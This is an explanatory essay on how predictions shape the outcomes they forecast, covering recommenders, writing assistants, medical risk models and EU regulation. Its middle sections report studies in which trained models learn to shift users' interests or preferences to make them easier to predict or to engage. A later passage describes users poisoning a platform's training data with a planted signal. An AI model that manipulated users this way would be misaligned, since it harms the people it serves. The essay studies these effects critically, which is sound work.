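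The evidence that engagement-based ranking promotes hostile posts is also mixed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement probably promotes them. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

In a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 social media users to their platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Four were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. As a group, the alternatives reduced polarization without a serious loss of engagement. This supports the view that a feed's effects depend on what its designers choose to reward, since all of these systems ranked posts for the same kinds of people.

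### Suggested words

A predictive keyboard offers its forecast as a suggestion that the writer can accept with a single tap. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos compared image captions that people wrote with and without suggestions. The suggestions helped people type faster, but their captions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. A company that tested its keyboard on these captions would find higher accuracy, even though the keyboard had not become better at predicting what people wanted to say.

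Language models can suggest whole sentences, which gives them more scope to make different people's writing alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects connected to their own cultures. The AI suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing and improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'.

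This loss of variety depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, but not with the original GPT-3. The similarity came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT supplied. The parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before, which suggests that the model had not changed their own writing.

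Suggestions can also influence what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned toward that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports similar shifts on other political and social issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Most participants did not notice the bias, and suggestions that appeared as they wrote changed their attitudes more than reading similar text did.

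The opinion experiments are strong evidence of influence, but the researchers had instructed the assistants to argue for particular views, not to predict what users were about to say. A model that could predict each writer perfectly would suggest the writer's own opinion and leave it unchanged. Ordinary writing assistants fall between these cases because they rely heavily on what people generally write. They are therefore most likely to change the writing of people unlike the majority in the training data, as happened with the Indian participants. Companies have since replaced the models used in most of these studies, so the effects today could be larger or smaller.

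### How a system can gain by changing its users

The influence on users described so far could have been a side effect of trying to show them what they want, but a system may also have an incentive to change what they want, because doing so can improve its results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its predictions by learning more about its readers, but also by making their interests more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict.

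A system won't necessarily act on this incentive. If training rewards a model only for its next prediction, the model gets no credit for making later readers easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" in this case. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal it, even if the reward stayed the same.

In the first test, a model predicted two random numbers, each zero on average. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable in the next round and therefore easier to predict. A model that minimizes only its current error should never accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

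The second test was a game in which a model plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. A model trained to maximise only its current reward should therefore never cooperate.

Models with ordinary training almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many models now accepted a worse result in the present for a better one later, though none had been trained to plan ahead. A model that happened to make its own future easier had a better score at the next round of copying, so its behaviour spread.

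Even without this method, one common learning algorithm sometimes cooperated. It learned from its own recent moves, and a model that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated. Because cooperating raised the next reward, cooperation seemed to go with higher rewards. Telling a model to ignore the future is therefore not always enough to remove its incentive to influence it.

The researchers also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in the topic the site put at the top, and those who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and the audience faster. The extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy. Below that, the method caused less change than ordinary training, so a system may have to be fairly good at prediction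 before it can exploit its influence.

One remedy was to keep moving the models between copies of their environment, so that any benefit from a change a model made would go to the model that replaced it. This worked well in the two simple tests but failed on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated readers to change, so the simulation can show that a training method increases such changes, but not that real readers change this way.

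### More engagement from different preferences

Population-based training revealed the incentive by accident, but developers deliberately design some recommenders to increase long-term engagement. These recommenders often use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined how such a system might affect its users' preferences.

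The researchers simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what the recommender showed them. Users with some preferences chose less randomly than others, which made them easier to keep engaged, so a recommender could gain by moving everyone toward those preferences. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. They scored each in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random.

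| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but what it showed people had no value to them by their original standards. Both recommenders shifted people's preferences, but the long-term one shifted them more. A penalty for unusual preference shifts largely solved the problem, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

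Carroll and colleagues propose treating a large departure from these baselines only as a reason to investigate. The scores do not show that the first two recommenders harmed anyone. If a few recommendations led someone to love opera, the recommender would also score badly by that person's starting preferences, yet few people would want a system that kept their tastes fixed. Preferences formed by random recommendations are also not obviously more authentic.

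The researchers also tried to predict the preference shifts before deployment by training a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overrated the one that shifted preferences most, predicting a total of 8.91 across its three scores when the true total was 6.33. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers already knew roughly how their simulated users made choices.

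### Have real recommenders done this?

The incentive probably exists in practice. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning for recommendations and significantly improved performance. Companies that sell forecasts of behaviour have a similar reason to make people predictable, as the scholar Shoshana Zuboff argues in her critique of that market.

But neither simulation shows that a deployed system has changed people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs. The experiment on X comes closest, because the algorithm increased engagement and changed which accounts people followed. But the experiment compared X's algorithm with no algorithm, and it did not measure whether users became more predictable. Engagement may have risen simply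 because the algorithmic feed was more entertaining.

A direct test would randomly assign users to a recommender that maximises either immediate or long-term engagement. After several months, everyone would get the same varied feed, and researchers would compare what the two groups chose and how predictable their choices were. If the long-term group had moved toward interests that were easier to satisfy, that would be good evidence that the incentive had an effect. Outsiders can rearrange a feed with a browser extension, but only the platforms can retrain the recommender, so they would have to run this test or allow it.

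## What it means to lose agency to a prediction

Influence alone does not reduce agency. Recommendations can lead someone to love opera, and a teacher's high expectations can raise a pupil's test scores, without making either person less able to run their own life. Agency involves several abilities, and a prediction can weaken one, such as the ability to choose among real options, while leaving the others intact. It can also make people overlook options they still have.

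### Four different losses

| What the person loses | Route most likely to cause it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | An institution acts on the prediction | A lender refuses a loan because of a low score |
| Control over their own aims | A platform arranges choices by the prediction | A feed leads someone to follow activists they would not have looked for |
| A say in how others judge them | Developers retrain the model on its own past decisions | A hiring system compares an applicant with people it chose earlier |
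| A sense of what is possible | The person hears the prediction | A pupil with a high dropout risk stops thinking about university |

Lost options are the easiest loss of agency to establish, because they do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. The imaginary cancer patients who stopped getting radiotherapy lost a treatment that worked, whether or not they knew about the model.

It is harder to tell when someone has lost control of their aims, because everyone gets their aims partly from other people. Philosophers of autonomy often ask whether a person would still accept an aim after learning how they came to have it. The opera lover probably would. Someone might not if they found out that a site had shown them angry posts because angry users stay longer. But a system that changes people's aims may also change the standards they use to judge the change, and then they might approve of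 almost any change.

A person can keep their aims and most of their options and still have no say in how others judge them. *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation about philosopher Carissa Véliz's book of the same name, describes a hiring algorithm that Amazon tried out. Most of the company's successful applicants over the previous ten years had been men, and the algorithm marked down CVs that suggested the applicant was a woman, such as by mentioning a women's soccer team. Applicants could not challenge that standard unless they knew about it. Retraining the algorithm can make this worse, because the hiring records it is trained on increasingly reflect its own past decisions.

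Keeping your data private does little to help. Autor (2026), reviewing a book by the economist Maximilian Kasy, explains that machine learning finds patterns across many people, so leaving your own records out of the training data would hardly change the model's prediction about you.

In 2020, after the pandemic stopped UK pupils from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. The pupils protested, and the government backed down and used their teachers' estimates instead, which were also predictions. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a podcast interview, Véliz suggests that the pupils got angry because the decision was public and affected them all together. People who lose out because of an algorithm are usually on their own and may not know that one was used.

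A prediction can also lead people to stop considering options they still have. An oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother, so he flees the couple he believes to be his parents and meets his real ones. In *The best books on Prophecy*, an interview with Warburton, Véliz says that if Oedipus had laughed at the prophecy, he would never have left home and it probably would not have come true. This fits badly with her advice elsewhere to treat predictions as invitations to defiance, because Oedipus was ruined by defying one. Someone who organises their life around proving a prediction wrong is still basing their aims on it.

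### The critics' case

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff defends "the right to the future tense", which is the right to imagine a future, intend it and bring it about. She objects to companies that collect data on people's behaviour and sell predictions of what they will do. Customers pay more for predictions that come true, so the companies gain by pushing people toward the predicted behaviour. Zuboff's main concern is therefore people's control over their own aims.

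The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy is more concerned with people's chance to challenge how they are governed. She uses the term "algorithmic governmentality" for governing through fragments of data and statistical profiles, which never requires addressing anyone as a person with reasons. People can break a law, defend themselves in court and argue that the law is wrong. A predictive system can instead change their surroundings so that they never get the chance to break a rule. If a football club's website shows every match as sold out to fans with a high predicted risk of causing trouble, those fans never break a rule and so never get a hearing at which they could challenge the rule.

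Véliz (2026) makes the broadest case in *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, arguing that predictions are "closer to commands than descriptions". When technology executives announce that every business will soon use AI, they are encouraging businesses to buy it. In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), a critical review of her book, Martin Cohen quotes its central lesson that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

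In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz illustrates this with a story about King Louis XI, whose astrologer foretold the death of a woman at court. When she died a few days later, the alarmed king arranged to have the astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him to predict how long he would live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. The king spared him because he believed this prediction, which the astrologer could have made without knowing the future.

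Other parts of Véliz's case apply even to institutions with good intentions. People cannot easily contest a decision that rests on pattern-matching instead of stated criteria. Self-fulfilling predictions also produce no sign of error. If a hiring system wrongly rejects someone, for example, nobody finds out how well they would have done the job. The book also links prediction to surveillance. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Véliz writes that we would be less interested in watching people if we were not trying to predict their lives.

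Véliz accepts predictions about populations, which public health depends on, but opposes using predictions about individuals to give or refuse them opportunities. She would rather people prepare for many possible futures than bet on one. When the interviewer in her conversation with McBrien and colleagues asked why people could not do both, she said they should, and that she could not live without her weather app.

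Véliz goes too far when she says, in the same interview, that telling someone it will rain amounts to telling them to take an umbrella. The monsoon forecast in Telangana didn't tell farmers how much to plant, as a command would have. It led some to plant more and others to plant less, depending on what they had expected.

Cohen objects to her claim that there are no facts about the future, pointing out that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. This dispute matters little, because a calibrated 30% risk of a disease can help a patient decide what to do whether or not there is already a fact about who will get it.

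Her rule about individuals is easiest to defend for jobs, loans and prison sentences. If hospitals followed it strictly, they would have to give up sepsis alerts, which are predictions about individuals and seem to save lives. Predictions about groups can also do harm, for example by starting a bank run.

### Can a predictable person be free?

Véliz writes that being able to predict what people will do is a sign of "manipulation and tyranny". As an extreme case, you can easily predict where someone will be tomorrow if you put them in jail.

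Suppose a friend finds a stranger's wallet and you are almost certain that she will return it. She is still acting freely. She is predictable because she is honest, and she would be no freer if she decided by tossing a coin. Turchin, in *human unpredictability is overrated*, points out that people value predictability when they cooperate. Employers want staff who arrive on time, and dancers need to know what their partner will do next. Predictability is a disadvantage in a contest such as judo, where a fighter who falls into a pattern is easier to throw.

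The friend and the prisoner are equally predictable, so we can't distinguish their cases by how accurate the predictions are. The difference must lie in why the predictions are correct. The friend would act differently if she had a good reason to, for instance if she recognised the wallet as her own, but the prisoner will be in the cell tomorrow however good his reasons for leaving.

Zuboff can accept all this. Promises are important in her account, and a promise makes a person more predictable, but that person chooses what others can rely on.

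Véliz could instead reply that outcomes such as school grades and evictions have proved hard to predict. If a company began predicting them with 99% accuracy, one possible explanation would be that it had started to decide them. High accuracy in predicting people's lives would therefore be a good reason to investigate, though not proof that anyone had interfered.

### Do forecasts widen people's choices?

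People often want forecasts because they want more control, and forecasts gave the Telangana farmers some. In the interview with McBrien and colleagues, Véliz says that knowing exactly where you will be in a year would be a tragedy, because it would mean that your destiny was sealed. That may be true of certainty, but a calibrated forecast rarely offers certainty, and a farmer who is told there is a 40% chance of late rain still has to decide what to do.

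It matters whether a forecast is about the results of a choice or the choice itself. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that their risk of a stroke is 20% without a drug and 12% with it. The patient can use these numbers to compare the two options. If the doctor says instead that the patient will probably not take the drug, that forecast may help the clinic plan its budget, but it doesn't help the patient decide.

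A risk score can look like the useful type of prediction when it is not. Doctors at the imaginary cancer centre used their score to decide who should receive radiotherapy, although the score contained no information about what would happen without the treatment.

The critics' best reply is that forecasts widen the choices of whoever gets them. The farmers received their forecasts directly, but a forecast of default goes to the lender, who uses it to choose, and may leave the applicant with fewer options. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, mentions software that screens out job applicants who are likely to join a union. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of this kind could help employers defeat workers' aims.

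### What AI adds to human expectations

Teachers and doctors made self-fulfilling predictions long before computers did. In the imaginary situations Naito and Shirado used, a human expert's prediction changed slightly more people's choices than an AI's did. Amazon's algorithm learned from past human hiring decisions. Critics of predictive AI therefore have to explain what AI makes worse.

Véliz argues that similar systems make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a good applicant with an unusual CV has a 50% chance of impressing any one employer, and applies to ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all of them reject the applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same model, it is 50%. When employers judge independently, one may also hire the applicant and find out that the others were wrong. If a shared model rejects the applicant everywhere, the mistake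 may never be discovered.

How much this matters depends on how similar the systems are. In the conversation between Véliz and Green, Véliz says that companies use pretty much the same algorithm, or at least the same data, but this is an assumption. Human employers do not judge independently either, since a shared prejudice can keep a whole group out of a profession without any software. On this argument, AI makes things worse only where it makes employers' judgements more alike.

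### Can you always prove a prediction wrong?

If someone tells you that you will turn left, you can turn right. Scriven (1965) built a philosophical argument on this in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. He imagined a contrarian, a person who wants above all to act differently from what a certain predictor expects.

Scriven proposed an experiment on himself to test whether the contrarian could defy a predictor who knew everything about him. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one all-knowing prediction.

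Scriven's main claim was stronger because it also covered secret predictions. If the contrarian has all the predictor's information and enough time to calculate, they can work out the prediction and then violate it. So no amount of information would let the predictor make a correct prediction.

The philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Richardson point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this argument assumes both sides can finish their calculations, even though each side's task depends on how much calculating the other does. Suppose that each needs one hour more than the other has. A predictor with six hours can then predict a contrarian with five, and a contrarian with seven hours can escape that predictor, but no pair of times lets both finish. For every predictor there may be a contrarian who can escape, but it does not follow that any single contrarian can escape every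 predictor.

Giving the contrarian unlimited time does not rescue the argument. The predictor could have unlimited time as well, and then neither might ever finish.

Lewis and Richardson did not dispute that a contrarian can falsify an announced prediction, so it matters whether a prediction is kept secret. A large lender, for example, has far more data and computing power than its customers, so they have little hope of working out its predictions themselves. If it keeps a prediction secret, they lose the chance to defy it.

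However, disclosure helps only with things that people control. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and proves it wrong. The driver has exercised agency but still has no insurance. An applicant who learns that a lender expects them to default is worse off than the driver, because they cannot prove the lender wrong without a loan.

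Defying predictions is also a poor measure of freedom. Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that it would be easy to build a device that falsifies any prediction revealed to it about its own behaviour. A lamp could be built to switch off whenever someone announces that it will be on, but it would still have no aims.

### Why a correct forecast may have no claim on your belief

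The proof that a correct public forecast can exist requires people's reactions to vary continuously with the forecast. It doesn't cover Scriven's contrarian, who jumps from one choice to the other, so the two don't conflict.

Forecasts that give a probability are harder to defeat. Scriven suggests that the contrarian can defeat these too, by doing something (100 − *r*)% of the time after hearing that they will do it *r*% of the time. But this is the coast road problem again, and a forecast of 50% is correct. To defeat that forecast, the contrarian needs a rule with a jump in it, such as always turning left when the forecast chance of a left turn is 50% or less, and turning right otherwise.

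Even then, the predictor can stay calibrated by randomizing its forecasts, as in Perdomo's example. But nobody can use those forecasts to guess the next turn, so the contrarian has lost no agency.

Scriven thought that sudden jumps in voters' response to a forecast were plausible in elections, because a forecast above 50% predicts a different winner from one below it. Suppose that 52% of voters would support a candidate without a forecast, but 5% of all voters would desert the candidate if a win were forecast. If the forecast is a win, the candidate gets 47% and loses. If it is a loss, the candidate gets 52% and wins, so no published forecast would be correct. If the candidate had 60% support instead, the forecaster could correctly publish 55%. Whether any forecast can be correct once published therefore depends on how many people react to it and how close the race is.

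The physicist Donald MacKay asked whether you should believe a prediction of your own choice. Suppose a scientist predicts your choice from a complete description of your brain and shows you the prediction. Believing it would change your brain, so the description would be out of date. MacKay concluded that until you make up your mind, there is no prediction that you would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, even if someone who kept the prediction from you could get it right.

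A self-consistent forecast can meet only half of this condition. Suppose a friend tells you that you will come to her party. If you believe her, you will keep the evening free and come. If you don't, you will make other plans. Either way, your belief will be correct. The depositors in the bank example are in the same position as a group, because a forecast of either certain survival or certain failure would be correct once they all believed it.

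A forecast can be correct once everyone accepts it and still give no one a reason to accept it beforehand. When an outcome depends on whether people believe the forecast, accepting it is partly a decision about what to do. Anyone who presents the forecast as settled fact hides that decision from the people who could make it. This is perhaps the best way to understand Véliz's comparison of predictions to commands.

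The argument is much weaker for coarse predictions that hold whatever the person believes. Your honest friend will return the wallet whether or not she accepts your prediction. Many people who learn their genetic risk of diabetes go on exercising as much as before, so telling them may not make the estimate much less accurate.

### Who gains the agency that people lose?

Kasy argues that the important conflicts over predictive AI are between different groups of people, although the technology is commonly described as machines taking control from humans. An AI system maximises a measurable objective, which is usually set by whoever controls the necessary data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy calls these resources the means of prediction.

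Autor calls this "almost self-evidently correct" and quotes Kasy's observation that different learning algorithms will all give roughly the same predictions. An institution's choices about which outcome to predict and how to use the result matter more. A model may estimate that an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying a loan, but the lender decides whether that is high enough to approve it.

Nowotny says that we lose agency when we attribute it to digital technologies and forget that humans created them. This is compatible with Kasy's view and helps explain how owners keep their power. An applicant who thinks a computer refused the loan is less likely to ask the lender to change its threshold. In the interview with McBrien and colleagues, Véliz also complains that opaque systems let people avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

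Kasy's account fits the union-screening software well, because the employer gains what the applicants lose. He also argues that AI is usually controversial because people disagree about its objective, not because it fails to achieve it. But people can lose agency without anyone else gaining it. At the imaginary cancer centre, doctors and patients wanted the same thing, yet the patients lost a treatment that worked and nobody gained anything. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, a change in the training method led the recommender to shift its readers' interests more, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

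The machine did not gain agency in these cases either, at least in the sense of forming its own aims. A risk score takes no action, so the claim that control passes to machines is more plausible for systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and choose many of the steps.

Autor also asks whether Kasy's argument is about AI in particular or about concentrated corporate power in general, and thinks the book does not fully answer. Autor argues for treating AI differently by comparing it with enclosure, in which landowners turned common land into private property. People put writing, pictures and music online for everyone, and companies used this work to train models that may now displace its creators. This is a good reason to worry about who owns AI, but it applies less to risk scores. Lenders turned people down long before they had machine learning, but with a shared model, one decision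 about a threshold can affect millions of applicants at once.

To find out who has gained control in a given case, one can ask who could have changed the outcome and whether the person affected could have persuaded them to change it. In Wisconsin, the education department chose the thresholds but let schools decide what help to give, so it gained little control over the pupils' futures. Pupils who had never heard of the system could not question either decision.

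## Safeguards and their limits

Each way a prediction can affect its outcome needs its own safeguards. A hospital can change what its model predicts, and a lender can collect better data before retraining, but neither change helps someone who loses hope after hearing their own risk score.

### Predicting the result of each action

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know what will happen with the treatment and without it. But ordinary risk models estimate how similar patients fared under whatever care they received. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of dying because hospitals had given such patients intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to send low-risk patients home, those with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

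The remedy is to predict the outcome separately for each available action. At the imaginary cancer centre, a model built this way would have estimated each patient's chance of survival with radiotherapy and without it. Doctors would then have seen that the treatment helped only patients with fast-growing tumours.

Comparing past patients who did and didn't get a treatment is not enough to show the treatment's effect. A model based on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders gives one hypothetical woman an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes blood pressure medicine, but 8% if she doesn't. The medicine probably doesn't cause the higher risk. Van Geloven and colleagues think that people who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, and the model doesn't include past blood pressure.

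The invented figures below show how this can happen. Half the patients have a history of high blood pressure, and the drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter.

| Patients | Share taking the drug | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of high blood pressure | 90% | 16% | 12% |
| No such history | 10% | 6% | 4.5% |

The drug lowers the average risk, which would be 11% if nobody took it and 8.25% if everybody did. It looks harmful because the average risk is 11.25% among people who take it and 7% among those who don't. A model can recover the first two figures only if the hospital recorded patients' histories and anything else that affected both their treatment and their health. More patients or a more powerful algorithm cannot make up for missing information.

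Including the wrong variables can also mislead. In a model of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million British adults, smokers seemed to have a lower risk, probably in part because the model included lung diseases that smoking causes. According to van Geloven and colleagues, France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies as a result. Randomized trials of treatments avoid these problems, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients.

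Developers often ignore the issue. A review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for ECMO patients found that all used data only from people who had received ECMO, even though 11 aimed to help doctors decide who should get it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports growing interest in better methods, including methods for treatment decisions that doctors revisit over time. These methods need a clearly defined action and a record of who received it, and Wisconsin's dropout system had neither.

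### Randomized tests of a deployment

Good predictions can still fail to help if staff ignore or misread them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen doctors but not others, and comparing what happens to their patients. The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts similarly randomized hospital wards. Randomizing doctors or hospitals rather than patients also prevents a doctor from applying what they learned from one patient's score to a patient in the comparison group.

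This requires many patients, because people in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital has *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then *n* patients provide only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) patients randomized individually. A trial of 20,000 patients in 40 hospitals, with 500 in each and a correlation of just 0.01, provides about as much information as randomizing 3,300 patients individually.

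Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is cheaper than running a randomized trial, but factors other than the model may have changed in the meantime. Monitoring only the model's accuracy is worse, because accuracy can improve while more patients die. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance.

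A trial also tests only one version of a model, but hospitals may keep updating the model. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) suggests calculating the score each patient would have received under earlier versions. Researchers can then compare patients with similar sets of scores who did and did not get the treatment. This method is useful when a new trial is impractical, but it relies on more assumptions than randomization.

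### Random exploration

A lender can fill the gaps in its data by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, which is called exploration. Suppose the lender rejects 10,000 applicants a year but lends to 200 of them, chosen by lottery. If 140 repay, it can estimate that about 70% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, give or take six percentage points. When it retrains the model, it counts each of the 200 as 50 people, so that they represent everyone it rejected. If a repaid loan earns €100 and a default loses €1,000, this information costs the lender €46,000.

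As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, a default makes the borrower poorer as well as reducing the lender's profit. In this example, 60 people end up with a default they would otherwise have avoided, though another 140 get a loan they can repay. Exploration is easiest to justify when it offers people something the model would have denied them and that they are free to refuse. Randomly withholding a treatment that works would be much harder to defend.

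Institutions can sometimes try out fewer models. If a lender knows the maximum extent to which people could react to a change in its model, it can calculate the lowest error an untried model could achieve and skip any that could not beat the current one. But few lenders know how strongly people could react.

### Held-out groups

Hospitals have the milder option of hiding the model's scores for some patients. Patients in this held-out group can get all the usual treatments, but their doctors make decisions without the score. Developers then retrain the model only on this group, whose outcomes the score has not affected.

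Without a holdout group, retraining can settle on a forecast that is correct but leads to poor care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors adjust the strength of treatment to the predicted risk, the model might settle on 30%. The patient then gets weaker treatment than the original 50% risk called for, and the risk stays at 30%, as predicted.

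The held-out group has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the score. Suppose that hiding the score causes an average harm of *a* to each held-out patient, and that the errors of a model trained on *n* patients cause a harm of *b*/*n* to each of the other patients. If there are *N* patients in total, the total harm is roughly *an* + *bN*/*n*, which is lowest when *n* = √(*bN*/*a*). A population four times as large therefore needs a held-out group only twice as large.

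Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, their two methods gave hold-out sets of about 10,300 and 13,300 pregnancies, or roughly 3%. These numbers are only illustrative because they had to use synthetic data for part of the calculation.

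In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that whether it is ethical to withhold a model's useful predictions from a patient's doctor depends on the model. They think it may be defensible for a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year, because family doctors have time to act and plenty of other information. They reject it for Epic's sepsis model, because a missed warning could kill someone within hours and patients may be too ill to consent.

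That objection assumes the alerts help. Epic's model did badly in an independent test, so a trial that withheld its alerts from some wards could be ethical until someone shows that the alerts work. A permanent held-out group is harder to justify, because a hospital should keep using a model only if it believes patients benefit from it.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, so the new model could be less accurate for people who rarely volunteer. Holding out whole clinics would treat everyone in a clinic alike, but care would differ between clinics. Chislett and colleagues point out that having no held-out group is also risky, since an outdated or badly retrained model can harm every patient it scores.

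### Uncertainty and explanations

The simplest safeguard for people who hear a prediction about themselves is to make its uncertainty clear, for instance by telling them how many people with the same disease-risk score will never get the disease. This might prevent some fatalism, but the benefit may be small because the genetic-risk trials found little sign of fatalism.

A single probability is not enough when the person using a forecast can still affect the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that standard ways of expressing uncertainty assume the outcome does not depend on what the user does next. A patient choosing whether to take a drug needs one range for the risk with the drug and another for the risk without it.

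People turned down by an institution may want to know what they could change. A lender might explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €200 more a month. This explanation correctly describes the lender's model, but an applicant who goes on to earn the extra €200 may still be refused.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's monthly income in hundreds of euros to twice their years in their current job, and approves scores of 40 or more. Someone who earns €2,800 and has been in the same job for five years scores 38, and is told that an income of €3,000 would have got them the loan. They move to a job that pays €3,300, but their time in the job falls to zero and their score to 33. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) argues that explanations need a model of cause and effect to be truly useful to people trying to change a decision. It also gives the example of a woman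 who is told she would have got the loan if she had not been a woman. She can't act on that, but it may be good evidence of discrimination.

Explanations also make it easier for applicants to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. A lender that expects this may raise its threshold, which honest applicants then have to meet too.

### Control over rankings

Platforms can let users choose how to rank what they see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that does not rely on profiling. However, the experiment on X suggests that this option may come too late for people who already follow accounts the algorithm led them to.

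Competition might limit a platform's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple model in which two platforms with interchangeable services have no performative power, because users can switch without losing anything. Real platforms are not interchangeable, because users who switch would have to leave behind their contacts and history.

Users can also act together to change what a platform's model learns. Suppose a share α of users add the same rare signal to their posts, such as an unusual phrase, and label those posts with the category they want the model to predict. If ξ is how often the signal occurs naturally, a model that learns perfectly from these data will give a post with the signal the desired label with a probability of at least

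1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

If 1% of users take part and the signal otherwise appears in one post in 10,000, they succeed at least 99% of the time, because nearly all the examples with that signal come from them. If the signal already appears in 1% of posts, the formula guarantees only a 1% success rate.

Researchers have studied similar strategies for promoting lesser-known musicians and raising drivers' pay on ride-hailing platforms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the group gains more when the platform's predictions have more influence on income, so users of a powerful platform have more reason to organise. But the platform could filter out the signal, and fraudsters could use the same strategies.

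### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each EU country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, including the police.

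The ban still permits many kinds of prediction. Police can generally forecast where crime will happen, as PredPol did. They can use AI to help assess whether someone was involved in a crime if they already have objective facts linking that person to it. They can also predict whether a person will offend from a profile combined with other evidence, although the Act classifies such systems as high-risk.

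Many systems for credit scoring, hiring and school admissions are high-risk too. Their developers and users will have to manage risks and ensure human oversight, among other duties. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the European Commission reopened the law instead of helping people implement it.

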